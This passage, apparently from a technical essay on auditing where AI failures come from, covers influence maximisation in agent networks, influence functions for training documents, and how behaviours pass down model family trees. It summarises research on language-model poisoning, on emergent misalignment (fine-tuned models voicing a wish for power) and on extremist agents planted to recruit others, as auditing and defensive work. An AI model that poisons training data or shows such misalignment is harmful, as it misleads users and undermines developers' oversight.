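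In the same year, Wei Chen, Tian Lin and colleagues published a method that needs less computation, also under the title *Robust Influence Maximization*. It runs greedy selection once with every probability at the bottom of its interval and once with every probability at the top, then keeps whichever set spreads further at the bottom values. The set's true spread is at least its spread at the bottom values, and the true optimum is at most the optimum at the top values. Comparing these bounds gives the auditor a guaranteed minimum for the set's spread relative to the optimum on this particular graph. If that minimum is low, the intervals are too wide to support a ranking and the auditor needs more measurements.

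### Edges missing from the graph

All of these methods assume that the auditor at least knows which edges exist. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) gives an example of what happens when the auditor does not. Huang studied three hateful posts and one harmless post on Bluesky, a social network where follow links are public. For each post, the graph contained the original poster, the accounts that reposted it and the follow links among them. Every account in the graph had spread the post, so a correct model should be able to reach them all.

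Huang then set every transmission probability to 1, so that a repost always activated every follower in the graph.

| Post | Size of the real cascade | Reached with every probability at 1 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against transgender people | 2,241 | 182 | 8% |
| Against Muslims | 2,714 | 407 | 15% |
| Against diversity programmes | 2,929 | 712 | 24% |
| Harmless, about entertainment | 3,919 | 3,400 | 87% |

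Most people who reposted the hateful posts had no chain of follow links leading back to the source. Huang suggests that they found the posts in algorithmic feeds. That is plausible, but the follow links don't show how anyone found a post.

Missing edges also distort the probabilities estimated for the known edges. Huang looked for the single probability that best reproduced the size of each real cascade. For all three hateful posts it was 1, the highest value available, which would mean that everyone who sees a hateful post from an account they follow reposts it. The estimates were this high because the known edges had to make up for the missing ones.

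The same gap can make the original poster look too important. To reconstruct who had passed a post to whom, Huang assigned each repost to the most recent earlier reposter that the account followed, or to the original poster if there was none. For the post against transgender people, this assigned 1,891 reposts to the original poster. At most 182 of them can have come from that person's followers, because followers are always reached when every probability is 1, so the rest were assigned by default.

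Agents also find things through search engines, shared memory and package registries. If an auditor's graph leaves these out, greedy selection can't choose them and may instead choose a prominent agent that had little to do with the spread. The auditor can check for such omissions before ranking anything by setting every probability to 1 and calculating the share of observed failures that the known origins can reach. A low share means that the graph is wrong, and better probability estimates won't fix it.

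### Predicting influential people

*Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) used simulations, mostly of threshold models, to test whether a small group of people sets off large cascades, as marketers have long hoped. It compared cascades started by the most influential 10% of people with those started by average people. Influential people set off larger cascades, but in most conditions the advantage was modest. Large cascades depended mainly on whether there were enough easily influenced people to keep them going.

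Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) followed 74 million links that 1.6 million users had posted on Twitter. Their paper, *Everyone's an Influencer*, reports that the largest cascades tended to come from users with many followers and past success at spreading links. But most users with those traits didn't start a large cascade on any given occasion, and predictions for a particular user or link were unreliable. The paper advises marketers to target many people and rely on the average effect.

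Later studies partly contradict this. In *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, Aral and Walker (2012) randomised which friends received messages about a product on Facebook. They found that people differed in both influence and susceptibility, and that influential people were less easily influenced. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) waited until a photo on Facebook had a few reshares and then predicted whether the number would double. They were right about 80% of the time, and the speed of the first reshares was among the best predictors. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) again used Twitter data and explained less than half of the variation in cascade size, even with a very large dataset. They argue that part of the remaining variation is due to chance, which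 no model could predict.

Expected spread is an average, so it can rank sources correctly even if single cascades are unpredictable. This ranking is enough for an auditor who wants to prevent future outbreaks and can protect many nodes. It is much less useful for investigating a single outbreak, which may well have started at an ordinary node and spread widely by chance.

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) prove in *Just a Few Seeds More* that, for several families of random networks, choosing slightly more seeds at random spreads information about as far as choosing the best seeds with full knowledge of the network. When a behaviour spreads easily, almost any seed soon reaches the large connected part of the network, and from there the cascade is the same whichever seed started it. Different nodes then have such similar values of σ that ranking them gives little information.

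### Extremists at the centre

Researchers have begun to test the effect of position in networks whose members are language models. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated 104 agents during a disease outbreak. The researchers instructed five of them to oppose vaccines, masks and health experts, recruit others and never change their minds. The rest had ordinary personas and rated their own views on six seven-point scales. Agents had six neighbours on average. The researchers placed the extremists at random, in the positions with the most neighbours, or in a connected cluster around such positions.

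The table gives the average shift of the whole population towards the extremists' answers, in points on the scale. In the runs with recovery, agents could stop spreading the extremists' message.

| Placement of the extremists | Without recovery | With recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3.157 | 3.152 |
| Agents with the most neighbours | 3.146 | 3.662 |
| Connected cluster | 3.109 | 3.372 |

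The largest possible shift was about 4.5 points. Random placement produced 70% of that shift, both with and without recovery. Central placement increased this to 81% with recovery, but made no difference compared with random placement without recovery.

These results are weaker evidence about agents than they seem, because the agents didn't decide whether to pass the message on. A standard epidemic simulation determined whom the message reached and how strongly, and the language models only reacted to what they received. Without recovery, the message can eventually reach everyone from any starting point in a connected network, so σ is the same for every seed set and choosing seeds by position can't increase it.

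With recovery, an infected agent passed the message to each neighbour with probability 0.45 per step and recovered with probability 0.1. If it tries its neighbours before it can recover in each step, it infects a given neighbour before recovering with probability 0.45/(1 − 0.55 × 0.9), or about 89%. The message should therefore still have reached nearly everyone. The extremists never recovered, so the simulation continued until every agent had been reached, and agents that had recovered by then counted as less exposed. Central extremists probably reached everyone sooner, when fewer agents had recovered. If so, their advantage comes largely from this scoring rule. The figures are also averages of only three runs, without error estimates.

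The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of position. In a separate election scenario with random placement, the population shifted by 2.8 to 2.9 points when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus, but by 0.9 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude agents moved by 2.5 points in the first round and then largely moved back. In a financial-crisis scenario, one randomly placed extremist shifted the population by 2.80 points and ten shifted it by 2.83, so a better position could not have added much.

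### Strong agents and false claims at the centre

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of position with capable agents instead of harmful ones. The agents had to colour a graph, each choosing a different colour from its neighbours. Two agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters and the rest on a weaker one with 1.5 billion. The researchers put the two strong agents either on the nodes with the most neighbours or on those with the fewest, and counted the neighbouring pairs that ended with the same colour.

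| Network | Conflicts, strong agents at the centre | Conflicts, strong agents at the edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few large hubs, 16 agents | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| Small-world, 16 agents | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| Small-world, 32 agents | 33.0 | 30.1 |

On networks with hubs, the advantage of the centre grew from 1.5 conflicts with 8 agents to 10.6 with 50. In a small-world network, where most agents have about the same number of neighbours, the advantage shrank and then changed sign. Liu and colleagues call this reversal suggestive because they didn't record results for individual runs, so it could be noise. Even so, an agent's position can only matter much if agents' positions differ. On a team coding task where each agent was scored on its own milestones, the advantage also changed sign, from +0.61 in one replication to −0.58 in another.

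The coding and colouring results are indirect evidence about failures, because they concern help and a good colouring doesn't spread like a contagion. The same researchers also put a harmful source at a hub, where it repeated a wrong answer to 23 other agents that had to pool their clues. The group was right 5% of the time when attention was narrow and 77% of the time when it was wide. But the researchers never moved the harmful source to the edge of the network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from its position.

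Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let agents choose their own connections while they answered questions, then froze the network and ran five more rounds of communication. They report that false claims from central agents spread faster and further, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. However, their figures don't separate claims from central and peripheral agents. They show that hallucinations became less common over the rounds in networks where the more reliable agents had become central, and more common where the less reliable agents had.

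In these networks, "Explainer" agents attracted more attention and became more central than "Verifier" agents, even when the Verifiers ran on a stronger model. This is perhaps the more useful finding for an auditor, because changing a single line in an agent's instructions could change the graph, and the auditor would then have to measure it again.

### Seeds that spread cooperation

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, call an agent that is a good influence a "seed agent". They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on arguments for cooperation and put it in a team with four unmodified copies of the same model. The team played ten rounds of a game in which betraying the other team gives a higher payoff in any single round, but both teams do better if both cooperate. Each round, the five agents spoke in turn and then voted. One seed agent raised the rate of cooperation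 from 24.8% to 62.2%.

Part of this increase does not depend on persuasion, because the seed also votes. When seeds could announce their votes but not argue, a team with one seed cooperated 38% of the time. So the seed's vote and example account for about 13 of the 37 percentage points, and its arguments for about 24. A seed trained to argue for betrayal had the opposite effect, cutting cooperation among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B from 62% to 13%.

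Hsing and colleagues didn't choose their seeds by position. Every agent in the team hears all the others, so positions differ only in speaking order. In a second environment, 100 agents moved around a grid and traded in pairs. The researchers varied only the share of seeds there, so the paper doesn't establish where seeds should go. Ordinary agents started to treat one another clearly better when half the population were seeds.

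The study also includes a removal test, which is rare. Once teams had reached stable cooperation, the researchers replaced the seeds with unmodified agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had contained one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three. Those teams still had the results of earlier rounds in memory, which may have sustained some cooperation. If harmful habits persist in the same way, removing the agent that introduced one would undo only part of the damage.

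### The experiment that is still missing

No published study seems to have measured the transmission probabilities in a network of AI agents, run greedy selection on them and then removed the chosen agents to see whether a failure spreads less. The closest studies each did only part of this. Itkin placed correctors on agents with many neighbours, but did not measure the edges or use greedy selection. Hsing and colleagues removed sources, but only ones they had planted themselves.

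Huang comes close to such a test in a simulation where a language model predicted whether each Bluesky user would repost. Removing the 10% of accounts with the most history of engaging with toxic posts shrank two of the three hateful cascades by 7.5% to 12.9%. However, removing 10% of accounts at random should also shrink a cascade by about 10%, because those accounts can no longer repost. Huang didn't test random removal. The third cascade grew. In the independent cascade model, removing nodes can never increase the expected spread, so the growth was either chance or a sign that the simulated users' decisions depended on who else had reposted.

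A proper test would be feasible with agents. The researchers would measure the edges on one set of tasks and run the outbreaks on another, so that errors in the measured edges couldn't make the method look better than it is. They would then replace five agents with copies that can't pass on the failure, choosing the five by greedy selection on expected spread, by estimated reduction in spread, by number of neighbours or at random. They would test each choice with the same starting failures. If greedy selection did no better than counting neighbours, the auditor could skip the tens of thousands of runs needed to measure the edges.

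## Training documents as sources

An auditor can test an agent with and without a bad document in minutes. Testing a training document is much harder, because removing it means retraining the model. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate how removing a training example would change the model without retraining it. They call this effect the example's "influence".

The influence of a training example is the difference between two versions of one model, trained with and without that example. In influence maximisation, influence means expected spread, which counts everything a document reaches through any number of steps and is never negative. A training example's influence can be negative, because an example can also suppress a behaviour, and it depends on what else is in the training set. If the training set contains two copies of a document, removing one may change nothing,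 however far the document's claims could spread.

### The influence function

The influence function approximates the effect of retraining from a single trained model. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts it. Training looks for the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss over n examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the function by giving one example z a little extra weight ε:

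1. The new weights minimise the average loss plus ε × L(z, θ).
2. At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes, one for each weight.
3. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H × (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. The weights therefore shift at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer. By the chain rule, φ changes at the rate

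I(z) = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set. It describes how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂ in each direction, so multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the shift larger in directions where the loss rises slowly. The factor ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ converts the shift in the weights into a change in the behaviour. Removing z means setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is −I(z)/n.

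Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and learns the average of its training values, which are 0, 0, 10 and 10. Its loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)², so θ̂ = 5 and H = 1. If φ is the average itself, then I(10) = 5, and the formula predicts that removing one 10 lowers the average by 5/4 = 1.25. The average actually falls from 5 to 3.33, a drop of 1.67. The prediction is off because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight, and removing one of only four examples is a large change.

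Applying the method to language models introduces other errors. The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is not true of a large neural network. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use a rough approximation.

### A graph of documents and behaviours

To treat training documents as seeds, an auditor can draw a graph with documents on one side and behaviours on the other. A behaviour might be a wrong answer to one particular question. An edge from document d to behaviour b has probability p(d,b), the chance that training on d would by itself make the model show b. If documents act independently, the expected number of behaviours that a set S of documents causes is

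f(S) = the sum over all b of [1 − the product over all d in S of (1 − p(d,b))].

This is the independent cascade model on a two-layer graph, where f counts only the behaviours. The earlier coverage proof therefore applies, so greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum possible value of f.

Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical pages of bad financial advice, a and a′, and one page of bad medical advice, c. For each of five financial questions, a and a′ each cause a bad answer with probability 0.8. For each of five medical questions, c causes a bad answer with probability 0.5. With all three pages, the model gives 5 × 0.96 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.3 bad answers on average.

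| Pair of pages | Bad answers if the model trains only on this pair | Bad answers prevented by removing this pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a and a′ | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| a and c | 6.5 | 3.3 |

Pages a and a′ are duplicates that each score 4 when measured alone, while page c scores 2.5, so an auditor who takes the two highest-scoring pages gets the duplicates. Greedy selection takes a and then c, because a′ adds only 0.8 after a. Together, a and c cause more of the harmful behaviour than any other pair, but the best pair to remove is a and a′, because removing a and c would leave a′, which still scores 4 alone.

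An influence function estimates the effect of removing a document. In this model, removing d changes the chance of b by p(d,b) times the chance that all the other documents fail. For document a, this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per question, or 0.8 in total, compared with 2.5 for c. The pages that cause most of the bad answers get the lowest scores because removing one duplicate has little effect while the other remains.

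Independence is also a doubtful assumption for near-duplicates. If a model fails to pick up a claim from one page, it will probably fail to pick it up from a copy. The copy would then add even less than it would under independence, which doesn't harm greedy selection. But repetition may also teach a model something it would never learn from one page, in which case a later copy can add more than the first page did.

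There is some evidence for growing returns. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that roughly the same small number of malicious documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour, whatever the size of the training set. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a source because it supplied only a tiny share of the data. If the behaviour appears only once the number of documents passes some threshold, each document below it has a marginal gain of almost zero. Greedy selection could then overlook the whole group, as it overlooked the two documents that worked only together.

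### Adding up the scores of a group

The usual way to score a group of training examples is to add up their individual influences. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on five datasets with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that is quick to retrain. They removed 1,700 groups from each dataset, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. They built most of the groups from similar examples to try to make the approximation fail.

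The sums ranked the groups surprisingly well. Their rank correlation with the effects of actual retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the sums were generally too small, sometimes by a lot. The sum is also too small for the four numbers above. Adding the two scores predicts that removing both 10s lowers the average by 2.5, but it falls by 5, to zero. When data is added instead of removed, influence functions tend to overestimate the effect.

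Koh and colleagues could not explain why the ranking was so good. They constructed artificial data on which the predicted and actual effects were barely correlated or had opposite signs, so a good ranking is not guaranteed on a new dataset. Logistic regression also has a unique minimum, unlike the models an auditor would care about.

A good ranking of typical groups may still fail to find the most influential one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study the search for the k examples whose removal changes a model most. Even in linear regression, taking the k examples with the highest single scores can fail for several reasons:

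- **Underestimated outliers.** The influence function understates the effect of removing an example by a factor of 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. The most unusual examples suffer most.
- **Amplification.** Removing all c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, which is always more than c times. In the list 0, 0, 10, 10, each value has h = 1/4, so removing both 10s does three times as much as removing one.
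- **Cancellation.** Two removals that each raise the target can raise it less together than one of them does alone.

One remedy for cancellation is to remove the top example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again and repeat. This is greedy selection with marginal gains, whereas the usual shortcut ranks all the examples once. It works because the second example's score turns negative after the first is removed. The proof covers only pairs, and only when the best pair includes the single most influential example. In tests on regression, classification and a small neural network, re-scoring beat ranking once at every group size.

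Re-scoring doesn't correct for amplification, because it never reverses its first pick, and a cluster of copies can be the best group to remove even though each copy scores low. In the example with three pages of advice, re-scoring removes c and then one of the duplicates, which prevents 3.3 bad answers. Removing both duplicates would prevent 4.8.

The 1 − 1/e guarantee also no longer holds. *Most Influential Subset Selection* shows that a more accurate approximation of the removal effect is generally not submodular, and infers that the true effect probably isn't either. The true effect is not submodular even for a model as simple as the average of the four numbers, where removing the first 10 lowers the average by 1.67 and removing the second lowers it by a further 3.33.

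Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of examples. Let u_i = H⁻¹∇L(z_i, θ̂), and let H_φ be the matrix of second derivatives of φ. The predicted effect of removing a group S is then

(1/n) × the sum of ∇φᵀu_i over S + (1/2n²) × the sum of u_iᵀH_φu_j over all i and j in S.

The added term is large when examples push the model in similar directions. Estimates that included it tracked retraining better than plain sums did on six combinations of dataset and small model. Heo and colleagues also used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the scores of candidates that resembled those already chosen. This gave the best results on five of seven tasks. In the same setting, plain influence scores did worse than random selection.

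The correction comes entirely from the curvature of φ, so it misses some interactions. When φ is the average itself, H_φ is zero, and the corrected formula still predicts a drop of 2.5, but the true drop is 5. The corrected formula is better suited to choosing data to add than to finding a cluster of copies to remove.

### Which examples cause emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on bad career advice, for example, may give harmful answers about medicine or express a wish for power. Repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute, so researchers can check attribution scores by removing examples and training again.

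Kowal and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half the examples in each were harmless. Another model rated the trained models' answers for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the rating substantially, and training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a worse model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, Qwen's rating was near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on a small selection.

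The paper's own method, Concept Influence, replaces the model's output in φ with a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". It separated the data better than ordinary influence functions did. A crude shortcut, which measures how far each example points in that direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. The shortcut sometimes failed completely when the training data looked nothing like the misbehaviour, as with the maths mistakes.

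They also tried real conversations that volunteers wrote. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, but an "evil" rating of 0.8.

Part of the success on the mixed datasets comes from telling bad examples from good ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by using 5,900 examples that were all bad. They trained OLMo 3 7B on career advice, repeating each condition 12 times, and measured the share of misaligned answers to 44 questions.

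| Training data | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| A random 20% removed | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information, but removing the 1,180 worst examples prevented only about a ninth of the misalignment. The remaining data was enough to cause misalignment, and a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more of it than the full set. An auditor who wanted to stop the behaviour would therefore have to remove nearly all the data.

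The last row also contradicts the coverage model, in which removing documents cannot make a behaviour more common. Some bad examples evidently dilute the effect of others, so adding documents to the set can lower f, and the 63% bound no longer applies.

Training on 1% of the examples caused little misalignment, but 59 examples in batches of 16 give only four weight updates. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the top 1% recovered most of the misalignment and the bottom 1% caused hardly any. The small number of updates therefore explains much of what looks like a threshold in the number of examples.

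A training document's influence also depends on the model that trains on it, much as the chance of copying a cheat depended on the receiving agent. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Scores from another model were generally less effective for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores.

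### Web pages that fit the behaviour without causing it

These experiments trace misalignment to the fine-tuning data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier source, the web pages from which models first learn about villains and manipulation. They identified patterns in the internal states of four open models that corresponded to such characters. Strengthening some of these patterns made the models misbehave without further training. They then searched one million web documents for those that evoked the patterns most strongly, and found stories about villains, domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

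If those pages were the source, training on them should bring out the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues matched up to 1,000 of the documents with suitable questions, cleaned up the formatting and fine-tuned three models on them. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, in a run where 32% were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on these pairs gave 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random web pages gave 4.0% misaligned answers, so the content of the documents mattered, but it had more effect when rewritten as new questions and answers.

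The human-written pages may have failed because they don't read like an assistant's replies, or because text from a language model has some other property that matters. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also can't show that the pages were harmless in the original training, because nobody trained a model from scratch without them. The million documents are only a stand-in for training data that the developers haven't published. A document can match a behaviour closely and still not produce it in a test, so a score based on resemblance gives an auditor a reason to run that test but can't replace it.

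### Behaviour learned through rewards

In online reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own attempts. The model writes several attempts at a task, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a cause to test whether attribution could find it. Nautiyal briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer one nonsense word with another. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some attempts containing that answer earned a bonus.

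The planted cause did contribute to the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched setup, removing the attempts with a bonus and retraining reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

Attribution methods identified the training steps in which the model learned something, but within those steps they were no better than chance at picking out the attempts that had earned the bonus. Overall, about 40% of their top-ranked attempts had earned it, compared with 9% by chance. Ranking steps by the size of their gradient, with no reference to the behaviour, gave 39% to 42%. Gradient size did as well because the bonus created differences in reward, and this kind of training updates the weights only when rewards differ.

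Nautiyal then scored individual attempts, but the results were unstable. On one trained model, a method scored 0.62 (0.5 is chance) at separating attempts with the behaviour from those without it. On a new set of attempts from the same model, it scored 0.53, which is consistent with chance. The only signal that held in all three runs came from the gradient of the nonsense answer alone, measured where it occurred in real responses. Longer responses seem to mask this signal.

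The evidence covers one small model and one planted word. A more general problem is that deleting an early attempt changes the model, and therefore every attempt it writes afterwards, but an influence score that keeps all the other examples fixed leaves those changes out. A rewarded attempt makes similar attempts more likely, and these can earn rewards in turn, so the attempts themselves form a cascade.

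### Methods that disagree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Methods from the same family often agreed, but their full rankings matched only moderately. Rankings from different families had little in common.

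Agreement was somewhat better on which of two documents matters more. Most methods predicted another family's choices better than a coin toss, but only the methods based on shared words and those based on similarity in meaning predicted each other's choices with more than 65% accuracy. The comparison shows that an auditor's list of suspect documents depends heavily on the method, but it doesn't show which family is right, because Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models.

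Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data, then tried to find them by tracing the finished model's harmful answers back to the training data. Their method uses the model's internal states and their gradients. On Llama-2-7B, 99.6% of the top 100 examples it returned were harmful, compared with 5.6% for a classical influence function.

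However, a method that is excellent at recovering planted examples may be no better at finding the documents that changed a model's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues also trained on an even mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a ready-made classifier of harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, while influence scores did noticeably worse. Yet removing data by influence score changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

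Only retraining can settle whether an attribution is correct, and it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly eight months on a single GPU.

### From documents to websites and users

An auditor will often want to know about a website, a user or a data supplier, and how documents are grouped can determine what the audit finds. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces a shift in how language models handle certain topics to 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers. Scoring whole websites would identify only Wikipedia, which is far too large and useful to remove, while grouping the same text by editor would reveal the campaign.

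If documents act independently, the chance that a source s causes behaviour b is

P(s,b) = 1 − the product over all documents d in s of (1 − p(d,b)).

The auditor can use these probabilities in place of p(d,b), and the guarantee for greedy selection still holds when selecting sources. Adding up scores is simpler but exaggerates the influence of large sources. A site with 200 pages, each with a 1% chance of causing some behaviour, gets a summed score of 2 for a behaviour that can occur only once. The site's actual chance of causing the behaviour is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

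A source's size alone does not reliably predict its influence. Koh and colleagues scored the influence of whole sources in two datasets. In one, the sources were rules that automatically labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, while their accuracy made no clear difference. In the other, the sources were paid workers who wrote sentences for a language task. The number of sentences a worker wrote did not predict their influence, even though the most prolific worker wrote 35,000.

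Some sources also take more work to inspect than others. Suppose a site has 10,000 pages that cause 10 bad answers in total, and a user has made 20 edits that cause 4. The site ranks first by total, but an auditor would have to read 1,000 of its pages for each bad answer explained, compared with five of the user's edits. Dividing each source's marginal gain by the work needed to inspect it ranks the user first. Itkin's rule for placing correctors within a budget uses the same approach.

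Data owners can also manipulate the boundaries between sources. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which one owner splits its data into several groups to distort the valuation. Suppose A and B each hold data that would cause the same ten bad answers on its own. The Shapley value, which is a source's average contribution over all orders in which the sources could be added, gives each of them 5. If B spreads its data over nine accounts, each of which would be enough to cause all ten answers, A and the nine accounts score 1 each. B's combined score rises to 9, but each of its accounts now ranks below an unrelated source with a score of 2. A's score falls from 5 to 1, although its data is unchanged.

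Text that several sites have copied causes the same problem without intent to deceive. The auditor should therefore merge accounts with a common owner, group near-duplicate documents across all sources, and test the effect of removing each group as a whole.

Retraining may be practical for a shortlist of sources. Twenty candidates require 21 training sets, one with all the candidates and 20 that each leave out a different one. With 12 runs per set, as in the experiments on bad advice, the auditor would need 252 fine-tuning runs, which is feasible for a model with 7 billion weights. Testing every pair of candidates would add 190 training sets and 2,280 runs, so the auditor would probably test only the pairs that share near-duplicates. Repeating the original training of a large model even 21 times would take far too much compute.

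## Models that inherit behaviour from other models

Developers usually start from an existing model instead of training a large one from scratch, and the new model may keep behaviours that nobody looked for in the old one. An auditor who can't afford to retrain a large model to test the effect of its training documents can still investigate which models passed a behaviour on to others.

In this graph, each node is a model, and an edge runs from each model to every model derived from it. Developers can derive a model by fine-tuning an existing one or by merging several, which means combining their weights, usually as a weighted average, without further training. They can also train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which doesn't copy any weights.

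### Why a family tree suits the cascade model

A family tree of fine-tuned models fits the independent cascade model better than most networks of agents do. Its edges point one way, because changes to a child don't affect its parent. Each child has only one parent, so the auditor doesn't need to know how several exposures combine. A developer derives each child once, always after its parent, so a behaviour has one chance to pass along each edge. Released weights don't change, so a model doesn't recover from a behaviour unless its developer replaces it.

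Suppose a base model has three children, each child has four children of its own, and a model inherits a behaviour from its parent with probability 0.6. A grandchild of the base then has it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so

σ({base}) = 1 + 3 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.36 = 1 + 1.8 + 4.32 = 7.12,

σ({child}) = 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4.

Greedy selection picks the base first. Each child is then already active 60% of the time, so picking one adds its expected spread of 3.4 only in the other 40% of cases, or 1.36 on average. With a budget of three, greedy selection picks the base and two children, for an expected spread of 9.84. Picking the three children instead would give 10.2, so greedy selection falls slightly short of the best set even on this small tree.

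The tree also saves tests once the auditor knows that the base model has the behaviour. If the behaviour passes only along edges, the descendants of a clean child are also clean and don't need testing. The auditor can therefore test the three children first, then only the children of those that fail. On average 1.8 of the three fail, so this takes 3 + 1.8 × 4 = 10.2 tests instead of 15. Deleting the base model would not repair its descendants, because each has its own copy of the weights.

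This shortcut is unreliable if the failure can begin partway down the tree. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open models, reports that further training and distillation may systematically weaken a model's safety. A safe parent could then have several unsafe children because of how their developers trained them.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Most of the trees are broad and shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1 family, for example, has 147 models, and only two of the base model's 18 children have children of their own. A few trees, though, reach almost 40 generations.

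Most fine-tuning chains are short, which affects how to choose nodes. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 parent-child pairs linked by fine-tuning, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. If each model had a 0.6 probability of passing the behaviour to each child, about 87% of the expected spread along these chains would go to direct children. Counting a model's children should therefore rank most models about as well as computing σ. The main exception is a model whose parent is already on the auditor's list.

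By February 2026 the recorded network had grown to 685,139 models (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*). Most models have few or no children and a small minority have a great many, so the obvious candidates are easy to find. Only 14,455 are merges, which means the one-parent assumption holds for nearly all the others.

Laufer and colleagues also measured how traits change between parent and child models. The licence differs in 15% of pairs and the task in 23%, and a child's documentation is about half as long as its parent's. These traits come from the descriptions that developers post, so the rates can't be used as the probability that a child inherits its parent's behaviour.

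Two children of the same parent model resemble each other in their traits more than either resembles the parent. If each child inherited a trait independently with probability 0.6, the opposite would happen. A child would match a parent that has the trait 60% of the time, while two children would match each other only when both inherit it or both lose it, which is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. Laufer and colleagues explain the pattern by children changing in the same direction, such as from supporting many languages to supporting only English. If popular training data gave several siblings the same fault in this way, the fault could easily look inherited, so the auditor should test the parent before concluding that the fault came from it.

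### A flawed file or an inherited behaviour

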